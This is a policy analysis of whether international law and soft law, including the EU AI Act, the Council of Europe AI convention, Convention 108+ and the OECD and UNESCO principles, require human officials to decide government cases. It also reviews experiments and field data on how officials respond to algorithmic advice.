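The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the AI part of the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records Parliament's vote of 16 June, and the Council followed on 29 June. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. Articles 14, 26 and 27 were all postponed. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, was not. However, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were also postponed, so people may struggle to use that right before December 2027.

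Authorities have longer to comply for systems they already use. If a system is on the market or in service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An agency that began using AI for disability claims in November 2027 could run it unchanged for more than two and a half years before the high-risk duties applied.

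The grace period applies to a type and model of system rather than to each copy. According to a recital in the Omnibus, a supplier that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones without further obligations. A second agency could apparently buy the same product in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. The deadline for qualifying as an existing system was originally 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus extended it by sixteen months. AI components of the EU's large shared databases, such as those for visas and border crossings, have until 31 December 2030 to comply if they were in place before 2 August 2027.

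The European Parliament and the Council of the EU attributed the delay to unfinished preparations. The technical standards that would show providers how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them. They argued that keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission's guidelines were due on 2 February but the draft came out only on 19 May, and that more than 110 EU-based businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause. These reasons concern the readiness of suppliers and regulators, not any advantage that foreign governments had gained by automating.

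Digital-rights groups, including EDRi, opposed delaying the Act because the delay would expose people to high-risk systems for longer without its safeguards. Their objection is most convincing for duties that don't depend on technical standards. An agency doesn't need a European standard to give a supervisor the authority to overrule its software, or to tell a claimant that it used AI in her case. The Omnibus also softened a duty that already applied. Authorities previously had to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

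One argument for the delay is that overseers depend on what the provider builds and documents, and a provider without standards may not know what to supply. That is a fair reason to postpone Article 14 and perhaps the staffing duty in Article 26, but it does not seem to justify a delay in telling people that AI is involved in decisions about them.

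## What does the Council of Europe's AI convention oblige governments to do?

The Framework Convention requires governments to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its text does not require a person to decide a case or even to review a machine's decision. It could still become a shared standard beyond the EU, since its signatories include Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States. But by late October 2026 only the EU had ratified it, and it was not yet in force.

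Stoyanova (2025) explains in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that a framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves states considerable freedom in applying them, whereas an ordinary convention imposes fairly concrete duties and gives rights to people or companies.

### Duties in the public sector

Article 3 applies the treaty to AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It covers all public authorities, including municipalities, and companies that act on their behalf. If a city hired a firm to score housing-benefit claims, the state would be responsible for the firm's system.

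The treaty does not cover some of the software that decides claims. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters took their definition of AI from the OECD. That definition, like the AI Act's, leaves out simpler programs that only carry out rules written by people.

| Article | What a government must do | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 4, human rights | Keep its use of AI consistent with the human-rights law that already binds it | How to achieve this |
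| 5, democracy and the rule of law | Try to prevent AI from undermining democratic institutions, judicial independence and access to justice | Which risks need new rules |
| 8, transparency and oversight | Have adequate requirements for both | Whether officials, auditors or regulators do the overseeing |
| 14, remedies | Document systems that could significantly affect human rights, give people enough information to contest a decision, and let them complain to an authority | What counts as a significant effect |
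| 15, procedural safeguards | Provide effective safeguards where AI significantly affects human rights | Which safeguards, beyond those that existing law requires |
| 16, risk management | Assess and reduce risks before and during use, and consider whether to ban some uses | The method, and which uses are unacceptable |

A government can meet many of these duties with laws it already has. The treaty usually requires states to "adopt or maintain" measures, and the drafters accept existing measures as readily as new ones. Circulars and non-binding guidance can also count. A benefits agency might therefore notice no change when its country ratifies the treaty.

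Article 4 creates no new human rights. Stoyanova criticises it for not specifying what existing rights require when an authority uses AI, although a study before the negotiations had identified this as a gap for the treaty to fill. She also finds the drafters' commentary confusing because it describes the state's duty as a duty to achieve a result. No state can guarantee that AI will never harm anyone, and human-rights law doesn't require it to. The test is whether the state knew or should have known about a risk, and whether it took reasonable measures. If software wrongly refused the disability claimant, the error alone would not prove a breach.

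Article 5 gives limited support to the argument from democratic control. The drafters mention the separation of powers and effective oversight of the executive, but not the check that officials provide by refusing a superior's wrongful order. A government could probably replace most of its officials with AI without breaching the article, as long as parliament and the courts could still hold it to account.

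Oversight in Article 8 is much broader than human oversight in the AI Act. The drafters' examples include audits, regulators, technical standards and public consultations. They encourage states to include human oversight, but an agency could arguably comply by having an independent auditor test its software once a year. Article 9, on accountability, also requires little human involvement. The drafters want decisions to be traceable to "specific individuals or entities", so it seems enough for the agency to answer for the result.

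People affected by a decision gain most from Article 14. It covers decisions that an AI system "substantially informed", so the disability claimant could use it even if an official had signed her refusal. However, each state decides what "substantially informed" means. Stoyanova also objects to the requirement that the effect be significant, because human-rights law normally provides remedies for minor interferences too, though the procedures may be less thorough. Under the treaty, a government could treat a small benefit cut as too minor to require documentation of the system that made it.

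Article 15 adds that states must *seek to ensure* that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, not a human, as appropriate for the context. The drafters give chatbots on government websites as an example. Under this rule, someone would know that a chatbot had answered her question, but not necessarily that software had assessed her claim.

Article 16 could help agencies find problems before they cause harm, because a risk assessment should, where appropriate, take account of the views of people whose rights are at stake. For example, an agency that showed its form to disabled people might learn that a single box for walking distance cannot record an illness that comes and goes.

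The committee that negotiated the treaty adopted a method for such assessments in November 2024. Its name, HUDERIA, stands for an impact assessment covering human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The method has four parts:

- an analysis of the system and its setting, to identify where risks might arise
- consultation with the people it may affect
- an assessment of how likely and serious each harm is, how many people it would affect and whether anyone could reverse it
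- a plan to prevent or reduce the harms, with later checks

An agency might decide in its plan that an official must approve every refusal. But HUDERIA is only guidance, and states may adapt it or use another method.

### Private companies, security and defence

The treaty is less strict about companies that do not work for the state, such as a bank that uses AI to judge loan applications. A government must address the risks they create, but it can either apply the treaty's principles and duties to them or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. It must declare its choice but can change it later. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records that Norway chose to apply the treaty's duties and Ukraine chose other measures. Stoyanova finds it hard to distinguish the two options clearly.

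This choice does little to weaken human decision-making in government, because a state can regulate its start-ups lightly without relaxing the rules for its benefits offices. That is harder in Brazil and Britain, where one data-protection law covers both.

The exemptions for security and defence are a bigger problem. A state need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, whether a ministry or a contractor carries them out, though these activities must still comply with other international law and respect democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. It does cover ordinary policing, unless national security is at stake, and if a system serves both security and other purposes, it covers the other uses. If a visa office used the same AI system to look for spies and to judge whether students could support themselves, it would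 have to apply the treaty to the second task.

Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for national security and most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effectiveness. The defence exemption matters most for coordination, because governments have good reason to fear a rival's automation of military administration and the treaty gives them no assurance about it.

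Research and testing are also exempt, but only while the system is not available for use and the tests cannot interfere with anyone's rights. The treaty would still apply to software that decided real claims, even if the agency called it a pilot.

### How human review disappeared from the treaty

The convention contains no explicit duty of human oversight, but the negotiations began with a much stronger proposal. Amoroso's *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?* (2025) traces what happened to it. In December 2021, the committee preparing for the negotiations proposed that the treaty should, at a minimum, require a right to human review of public-sector decisions that an AI system had taken or informed. The first draft, of June 2022, included a right to human review wherever such decisions could affect someone's rights or legal interests. It also required states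 to let people deal with a human where appropriate.

Negotiators had removed the right to human review from the draft by July 2023, and the option of dealing with a human by December. At the final reading, they also deleted a bracketed phrase recognising the importance of human review. The Council of Europe's human-rights commissioner called for an explicit right to human review in March 2024. In April its Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, unanimously urged governments to put human review back. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments, adopted the treaty in May without it.

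The drafting group met in private, so outsiders cannot be sure who was responsible for the weaker text. Amoroso cites press reports that countries outside the Council of Europe, especially the United States, opposed binding language on human involvement. Critics saw the weaker text as a concession to get the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel to sign. All four signed, but none has yet ratified, so they have only the limited duties of a signatory. Stoyanova is more cautious about the influence of particular states, because their positions remain confidential. She adds that such secrecy is normal for Council of Europe treaties.

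Her comparison of the published drafts shows that the negotiators also weakened the protection in other ways. The first draft required any use of AI in the public sector to have a legal basis, and required the authority to consider first whether the use was necessary and proportionate. A benefits agency would have had to justify its software before using it, much as Article 22 of the GDPR requires a law to authorise solely automated decisions. In the next draft, the equivalent rule applied only where AI "substantially" informed a decision and the result interfered with someone's rights. By July 2023 the negotiators had removed the rule. They also dropped the categories of unacceptable risk that would have led to bans, and the procedure that would have let national supervisors ban a system.

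### What the explanatory report is worth

Human review remains only in the explanatory report. On Article 15, the report says that where AI makes or substantially informs a decision affecting human rights, effective guarantees "should, for instance, include human oversight". This oversight may consist of human review before or after the decision. Where appropriate, the people who carry it out should have the necessary competence, training and authority.

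The legal weight of this passage depends on the rules for interpreting treaties in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 31, an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Article 32 allows the interpreter to use other material, such as earlier drafts, to confirm that meaning or to settle it if the words are ambiguous.

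Leading commentators treat some explanatory reports as part of a treaty's context under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, especially if government experts wrote them and no state objected. The AI convention's explanatory report seems to qualify, but it opens with a statement that it is not an authoritative interpretation. Amoroso therefore considers it supplementary material under Article 32. Stoyanova thinks it could count under either article.

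Their disagreement probably makes little practical difference. Amoroso points out that "should" makes human oversight a preferred safeguard rather than a compulsory one, and "for instance" weakens the sentence further. Article 32 also allows an interpreter to consult the drafts, which show that the negotiators removed a right to human review. A government accused of breaching Article 15 could cite this in its defence. Even if the passage were binding, software could still refuse the disability claimant first, because human review after the decision would be enough.

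Amoroso thinks that the duty to provide human oversight exists anyway, in general human-rights law. The European Court of Human Rights has consistently held that states must regulate dangerous activities, such as hazardous industry, to reduce foreseeable risks to people's rights. He argues that AI systems that decide about people pose this kind of risk because they make strange errors that even their developers may not understand. A person can catch many of these errors because, unlike the software, they understand what the case is about. Since no technical safeguard can replace human judgement at present, he concludes that states must provide human oversight. He finds support for this in the Convention's own duty to deal adequately with harm to human rights.

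This argument depends on whether people catch the errors. Amoroso concedes that officials who are short of time or afraid of blame may rubber-stamp the output. His phrase "at present" also matters, because the duty would weaken if software became better at finding its own mistakes. Human-rights law also requires only reasonable measures, and a state might argue that having officials read 100,000 refusals a year is unreasonable.

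Even if Amoroso is right, the duty would not have the same legal basis everywhere, because the European Court of Human Rights has no authority over the United States, Canada or Japan. He notes that other human-rights bodies also expect states to protect people from dangerous activities, but that expectation is much more general than a requirement that an official read a benefit claim in Ohio.

### The case for flexible wording

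According to Stoyanova, the preparatory study gave three reasons for a framework convention: detailed duties might be premature while the technology was still changing, states would be more willing to accept broad duties, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. Governments seem to value the freedom this gives them. When North Macedonia signed, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, welcomed states' ability to adapt the measures to their own legal systems and called it crucial for effective implementation, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*.

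Broad wording can also cover more cases, because the Convention, unlike the AI Act, has no list of high-risk uses. An AI tool that scores applications for a trading licence is not high-risk under the Act, but the Convention covers it if it could interfere with the applicant's rights. Stoyanova argues that the lack of risk categories does not necessarily make the treaty weaker than the Act, whose exceptions exclude some systems from the high-risk category. Hoxtell likewise considers the treaty more robust because its principles are not tied to a particular technology.

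The principles may become more demanding over time. Article 7 protects human dignity and individual autonomy, and Stoyanova suggests that in some contexts this could help establish a right not to be subject to a decision made by AI. A court would have to recognise that right, however, because the drafters' commentary on autonomy does not mention it.

The treaty's flexible wording is a serious weakness for a state worried about its rivals. Suppose one country has an official decide every disability claim, while its neighbour lets AI decide, audits the software each year and hears appeals. Both could plausibly comply with the treaty. The first country would then face the same competitive disadvantage as if neither had joined.

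### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The prediction that states would readily accept broad duties has so far held up better for signing than for ratifying. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories: the EU, 15 of the Council of Europe's 46 members, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Albania signed most recently, in June 2026.

Only the EU ratified the convention. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the ratification on 15 May at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*.

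Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The EU's ratification counts toward the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member, so the treaty still needs four more, including three from members. No EU country has signed in its own name, so those three will probably come from the 15 non-EU members that have signed. As LexBlog explains, the treaty then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if all four ratifications arrived before the end of October 2026, it could not enter into force until February 2027.

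In the meantime, signatories have a limited duty under the Vienna Convention not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A signatory that automated its benefits office would be very unlikely to breach this duty, because the treaty would allow it.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) suggests two reasons for the delay. First, ratification may involve a parliamentary vote, checks on existing law and new domestic rules. North Macedonia, for instance, plans a legal analysis before it ratifies. Second, entry into force would create a body that could monitor governments and develop common expectations of them.

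Portfolio also cites Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, who calls the treaty "expressive hard law". In his view, it is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal, and a government improves its reputation by signing without having to change much at home. If he is right, more signatures would not show that governments were ready to limit their own automation.

When the EU ratified, it made two declarations, neither of which narrows the duties of public authorities. In one, it promised to apply the treaty's principles and duties to private companies through the AI Act and, where relevant, other EU laws. But the Act's high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027, so the treaty could enter into force before the main rules the EU relies on take effect. The other declaration confirms that the treaty applies, within the EU's area of competence, to the territories where the EU treaties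 apply.

EU countries may continue to apply EU law among themselves on matters that the Convention covers. France and Germany will therefore deal with each other much as before. The treaty adds more to relations between the EU and countries such as Britain or Switzerland, which the AI Act does not bind.

### Monitoring and disputes

Once in force, the treaty would set up a Conference of the Parties, with a representative from each party. The Conference could propose amendments and recommend how to interpret vague terms. It could, for example, recommend that an official review every automated refusal of a benefit, which would restore part of what the negotiators removed. Its recommendations would not be binding, but the drafters expect parties to consider them in good faith.

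The Conference meets only at the request of a majority of the parties or of the Committee of Ministers, so much would depend on how active governments wanted it to be. The treaty sets no date for a first meeting, but the Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Any party that persistently objected could therefore delay them.

Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that, in a format the Conference decides. If the format required parties to state how many refusals officials reviewed and how many they changed, other governments would learn more about actual practice than they would from a list of laws and guidance. Amoroso proposes that the committee that drafted the treaty develop indicators of the quality of human involvement, which could provide this kind of information.

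Each party must also have at least one domestic body that oversees compliance independently and impartially, with adequate powers and expertise. This can be an existing body, such as a data-protection authority. The drafters would even accept an oversight function within a government department, as long as it was sufficiently independent of the officials it supervised.

The treaty does not provide for international inspections or penalties. Parties that disagree about its application must negotiate or choose another peaceful method, and the Conference can help only if both agree. A party can leave on three months' notice. The treaty is probably weakest on the last of the four tests for an agreement that removes a competitive disadvantage, because a government that broke it would risk little more than criticism.

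Parties may not use reservations to exempt themselves from particular duties, except under a clause for federal states whose central government lacks power over some matters. This exception could affect many decisions about benefits. For example, Nevada, not the federal government, employs the referees who rule on its unemployment claims. If the United States ratified the convention and the exception covered such claims, the federal government would have to refer the relevant provisions to the states with its endorsement, but Nevada could ignore them.

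### The more direct rule in Convention 108+

Another Council of Europe treaty, Convention 108, directly addresses solely automated decisions. This 1981 data-protection treaty has parties in Europe, Africa and Latin America. A 2018 protocol modernises it, and lawyers call the revised version Convention 108+. Article 9 of Convention 108+ gives everyone a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration".

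The article covers fixed-rule software as well as AI, so it would apply to a program that refused the disability claimant because of one number on a form. The agency would have to let her explain her bad days and take her explanation into account. The article does not explicitly require a person to do this, though it is hard to see how software alone could properly consider an objection its designers had not foreseen.

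Like Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 9 allows automated decisions that are authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, so a government that wants to automate could pass such a law. On national security, Article 9 is firmer than the Framework Convention. States can restrict the right on security grounds only through a law that is necessary and proportionate, whereas the Framework Convention excludes security activities from its scope.

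The protocol's explanatory report also carries more weight because, as Amoroso notes, the Committee of Ministers expressly endorsed it, which makes it part of the context for interpreting the treaty's terms. In it, the drafters describe a right to challenge a purely automated decision by meaningfully putting forward one's own views and arguments.

Convention 108+ has also been slow to attract ratifications. The protocol originally needed every party to Convention 108 to ratify it, but since October 2023 it has needed only 38. In 2025 it had a little over thirty. Until it takes effect, the 1981 text, which has no rule on automated decisions, still applies. Canada, Japan and the United States have not joined even the older treaty. The new rule would change little in EU countries, where Article 22 already applies, but it would commit non-European states such as Argentina and Uruguay, which have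 both ratified the protocol, to a similar standard.

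## What do the OECD principles and other non-binding commitments add?

Governments have accepted non-binding texts on AI more quickly than they have ratified treaties on automated decisions. By 2025, 48 countries and the EU had adhered to the OECD AI Principles, and every member state of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had adopted a recommendation on AI ethics. These texts have spread a shared vocabulary, but there is little evidence that they have kept officials in charge of decisions.

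### What the OECD principles ask for

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sets out five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations for governments. The OECD revised it in May 2024, and Principle 1.2 now recommends safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", in a manner that suits the context and the state of the art. The words "such as" make human oversight only an example of a safeguard. An agency arguably has the capacity for oversight if a supervisor could open a disability claimant's file, even if no supervisor does.

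Until 2024 the example was a "capacity for human determination", which sounds closer to a person deciding. In its review of the principles' first five years, OECD (2024) explained the change by saying that people might misuse AI systems or use them for purposes their designers had not intended. These published reasons did not concern government offices.

Under Principle 1.4, mechanisms should exist, as appropriate, so that people can override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The OECD added this provision after governments discussed the risk of losing control over AI at a summit in Britain in November 2023. It is about dangerous systems more than individual cases. An agency might comply because it could switch off its software within an hour, even if the software had refused 100,000 claims.

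Under OECD Principle 1.5, AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of their systems, according to their roles. They should also keep data, processes and decisions traceable so that someone can analyse what the system did. An agency can meet the principle as a body, without a named official being responsible for each refusal.

Principle 1.3 probably helps the claimant most, because it calls for information that would let her challenge the output, although neither the 2019 nor the 2024 version requires a person to hear the challenge. Under the 2019 version, she could base her challenge on plain information about the factors and logic behind the result. The 2024 version extends plain information to everyone the system affects, but only "where feasible and useful".

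All five principles apply to "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in a system's lifecycle, including those who deploy or operate it. This covers a benefits agency, a bank and the company that wrote their software. The principles do not require a person to make any particular type of government decision, such as refusing a benefit or detaining someone.

### Influence without sanctions

The OECD's governing Council can adopt binding decisions, but it issued the principles as a recommendation, which creates only a political commitment. The OECD expects adherents to do their best to follow the principles, and encourages them through reporting, comparison and advice.

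Twice a year, the OECD invites contact points in about 70 jurisdictions to report new AI policies, including their budgets and target groups. The answers go into a public database, which held 1,020 initiatives in January 2024. It also publishes guidance, reviews individual countries' AI policies and brings together more than 400 experts. Its digital policy committee must report to the Council on the principles by May 2029, and then at least once every ten years.

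A government can learn from the database that its neighbour has an AI strategy, an ethics charter and a training fund, but not whether the neighbour's officials still read benefit claims. The OECD also tracks AI incidents, but it started with those reported in international media, which seldom cover a single wrongly refused claim. Some adherents have asked the OECD to better monitor how countries apply the principles.

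### The OECD's advice on AI in government

In 2025 the OECD published a study of 200 uses of AI in government. One chapter, *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, reports that nearly half of these uses were meant to improve decisions, analysis or forecasts. All 200 could cause problems if governments designed or used them badly. Agencies often introduced AI piecemeal, with no overall arrangements for steering projects or learning from them. The OECD recommends stronger foundations, such as good data, along with guardrails and public engagement. The chapter's summary of Principle 1.2 mentions "appropriate safeguards" but not human oversight.

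The OECD also advises governments to start with AI uses that offer large benefits at low risk. Global Government Forum's *OECD urges governments to take ‘high-benefit, low-risk’ approach to AI* (2025) reports that this is meant to build "an initial level of maturity". The advice would probably keep refusals of disability claims with officials for a while, but it concerns the order in which governments automate tasks, so an agency that had gained experience with simpler ones could move on to refusals.

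Governments don't always follow that order. Using AI in courts and law enforcement carries high risks, yet uses in the justice system were among the most common in the study. The OECD suggests that tight budgets and growing backlogs, both domestic pressures, may explain this.

The OECD gives similar weight to the danger of moving too slowly. When it launched the study, it warned of skewed outcomes, technical failures and the exclusion of some groups, but added that governments also run risks if they don't adopt AI. Its later work repeats this warning, although the OECD also wants public administrations to use AI in ways that uphold rights and serve the public interest. This advice would give little reassurance to a government that wanted to keep its officials in charge, and might make it worry more about falling behind.

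### UNESCO's stronger wording

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) addresses states as users of AI and as lawmakers, and asks them to apply it "on a voluntary basis". It is more direct than the OECD text about what people should decide. If a decision may be a matter of life and death, or its effects are irreversible or hard to reverse, "final human determination should apply". The Recommendation also says that AI can never replace ultimate human responsibility and that states should not give AI systems legal personality.

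The rule on final human determination comes close to requiring a prior human decision, but its scope depends on what counts as hard to reverse. Deporting someone to a country where she faces persecution clearly counts. Refusing the disability claimant's benefit is a less certain case. If she wins an appeal, the agency can pay her the missing money, but it can't give back a flat she lost while she waited. Each government can decide for itself whether such a refusal is hard to reverse.

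UNESCO also recommends that people be able to put their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct a decision that affects their rights. Within two years of that recommendation, the negotiators of the Framework Convention had removed a right to human review from their draft. Many of the same governments took part in both processes, which suggests that they accepted human review more easily when it did not bind them.

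The UNESCO text has loopholes too. It allows people to hand over control to AI in limited contexts for the sake of efficacy, and it counts public oversight as a form of human oversight. A government could cite both passages to defend software that refused claims under a parliamentary committee's supervision.

### G7 and UN texts

The UN General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI, proposed by the United States, in March 2024. The resolution covers only non-military AI and encourages states to promote human oversight, for example through review of automated decisions or, where appropriate, an alternative in which a person decides. The Global Digital Compact, which the Assembly adopted that September, calls for robust human oversight but does not identify decisions that a person must take. In 2025 the Assembly also created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between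 governments, but gave neither the power to inspect government offices.

The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, first concentrated on companies. In 2023 its Hiroshima Process produced a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In October 2024 the OECD and UNESCO published a toolkit for the G7 with guidance and examples for governments on AI in the public sector. At their June 2025 summit in Canada, G7 leaders promised to speed up the adoption of AI in public services while respecting human rights and privacy, but they did not promise to reserve any decisions for human officials.

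| Text | Closest it comes to a human-decision requirement | States that accept it |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Human oversight, as an example of a safeguard | OECD members, including the United States, Japan and Britain; also the EU, Brazil and others |
| G20 AI Principles (2019) | "Human determination", as in the original OECD text | G20 members, including China, India, Russia and the United States |
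| UNESCO Recommendation | A final human decision where effects are hard to reverse | All 193 members in 2021, including China, India and Russia |
| UN resolution of March 2024 | Encouragement of human review or a human alternative | Adopted by the General Assembly without a vote |
| G7 statement of June 2025 | Respect for rights and accountability in public-sector AI | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States |

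At the end of 2023, China, India, Russia and the United Arab Emirates had not adhered to the OECD principles. China, India and Russia have accepted similar principles through the G20, but that does not bring them under the OECD's reporting arrangements.

UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation* confirms that all 193 member states adopted the UNESCO text. The United States was not then a member, and UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) lists it as an observer at the negotiations. The United States rejoined in 2023 but announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

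### Did national rules change?

The OECD's clearest influence is on definitions. The EU AI Act and the Framework Convention both took their definitions of an AI system from the OECD, so all three texts exclude software that only follows rules written by people.

The principles also appear in many national policies. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that they had drawn on them for their AI strategies, while Denmark and Ireland used them in guidelines for the public sector. By early 2024, 41 adherents had a national strategy, compared with only a few countries in 2017. But AI attracted far more attention in those years, so many governments would probably have written a strategy anyway. A strategy can also endorse human-centred values without changing who decides benefit claims.

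There is much less evidence of changed conduct. The OECD's five-year review found progress on all ten principles and recommendations, but it relied heavily on governments' own reports. Some of its examples are older than the principles, so the principles can't have caused them, though the examples may have influenced the OECD. Norway's Public Administration Act dates from 1967, and France passed its law on the transparency of government algorithms in 2016. Canada's directive on automated decisions took effect in April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted its recommendation.

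A Dutch measure is a better candidate. According to the OECD, the Netherlands requires public authorities that use algorithms to carry out a fundamental rights assessment. However, the Dutch government had a strong reason of its own to act, because its tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. On human rights generally, the OECD found that adherents had mostly issued non-binding guidelines or initiatives.

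Some governments reduced the role of people after accepting the principles. Brazil adhered in May 2019, and two months later President Bolsonaro vetoed a provision to restore compulsory human review. Britain based its 2023 plans for AI regulation on the principles, then removed the general ban on solely automated decisions in 2025. Australia, also an adherent, introduced an aged-care tool that assessors could not override. It is hard to show that any of these governments broke a promise, because the principles do not say when a person must decide.

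### A step towards law, or agreement at no cost?

One argument for soft law is that it makes binding law easier to agree on later. Negotiators who already share a definition don't have to negotiate one, and the OECD's 1994 recommendation on foreign bribery led to a treaty three years later. Soft law also reaches countries that stay outside treaties. China and India have not signed the Framework Convention, but both accepted UNESCO's text on human determination. An official in either country who opposed automating deportations could cite that text, even though no court would enforce it.

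Most of the adherents that answered the OECD's questionnaire thought the principles had helped them, for instance by guiding national policy and aligning it with other countries' policies. But of the 46 countries that had adhered, only 17 answered a question about the opportunities of advanced AI, and only seven answered one about its risks.

The opposing view is that governments can claim agreement without having to act on it. UNESCO's text rejects the use of AI for mass surveillance, yet China joined in adopting it and still runs extensive camera surveillance. Some adherents told the OECD that they struggled to turn broad principles into practical measures, and several thought regulation was also needed. A political commitment can also lose support when a government changes. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council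 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

On the evidence so far, the sceptics are right about the competitive penalty. If states face a prisoner's dilemma, a non-binding text does not protect a country that keeps its officials, because its rivals can still automate. Soft law could do more in an assurance game, but states would need a clear promise and regular information about what other governments do. UNESCO has the clearer promise, and the OECD already surveys governments twice a year. Without waiting for a treaty, the OECD could ask them how many benefit refusals an official decided before they took effect, though governments would still be reporting on themselves.

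## Do human decision-makers change the outcome?

Officials who check software's results often let mistakes through and sometimes replace correct results with wrong ones. Careful checking is possible, but it takes time and staff that agencies have a reason to save. If a person's presence is enough to meet a shared human-decision requirement, states can comply at almost no expense, but the people concerned gain almost nothing.

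Suppose that each year an agency's software recommends 100,000 refusals and each official works 1,600 hours. If officials spend five minutes on each refusal, as in Nevada's plan for unemployment rulings, the agency needs about five officials. If they spend three hours, as Nevada's referees used to, it needs about 188. In either case, the agency would satisfy a rule that an official must approve every refusal.

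Stronger human-decision requirements make officials spend more time on each case. This costs the state more and puts it at a greater disadvantage to rivals that save money by automating. Whether the requirements are worth the cost depends on how much officials' work improves the decisions.

### Experiments with machine advice

Officials who rely too much on a machine, a tendency called *automation bias*, can miss a problem because the software gave no alert, or follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. Researchers have also documented the opposite, *algorithm aversion*, where people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

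Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, along with evidence that contradicted it. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, and two later experiments, with 904 participants and 1,345 civil servants, gave the same result. This is only partly reassuring, because people could defer too much to both.

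The second experiment also tested for *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, and the researchers suggest the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect might fade as officials forget it.

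The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory tool. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) and the team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe the experiment, which involved 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. One group decided alone. The others received recommendations from a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality, while a "generic" version used both and favoured men and Germans.

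The researchers told participants which version of the AI they had and warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Those warned still followed it as often as others followed the fair version. Without AI, participants had tended to favour women. The fair version removed that preference, while the generic version led participants to discriminate against women and Italians.

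But the professionals often went against the tool's recommendations. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, slightly more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this behaviour as algorithm aversion. The professionals ignored much of the useful advice but were still influenced by the discriminatory part, so their decisions neither matched the software's accuracy nor reliably corrected its bias.

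The EU Policy Lab (2025), which ran the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That seems right for this set-up, but a benefits office differs in important ways. The study's participants were not public officials, the applicants were strangers described by six characteristics, and each decision was worth a few euros. An official with a full medical file has more to check the software against and more reason to fear a wrong decision.

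### How often Polish officials overruled a tool

Field data show how decision-makers behave in their everyday work. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, or profiles, with different access to support. The program used a scoring system with fixed rules, not machine learning. Counsellors asked questions, selected standard answers and received a recommended profile, which they could change.

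Human decision-makers rarely changed the outcome. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite ministry figures showing that counsellors changed the profile in 0.58 per cent of cases, although 49.3 per cent of counsellors had done so at least once. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) put corrections below 4 per cent in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*. Under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, a score that officials followed so consistently might itself count as the decision.

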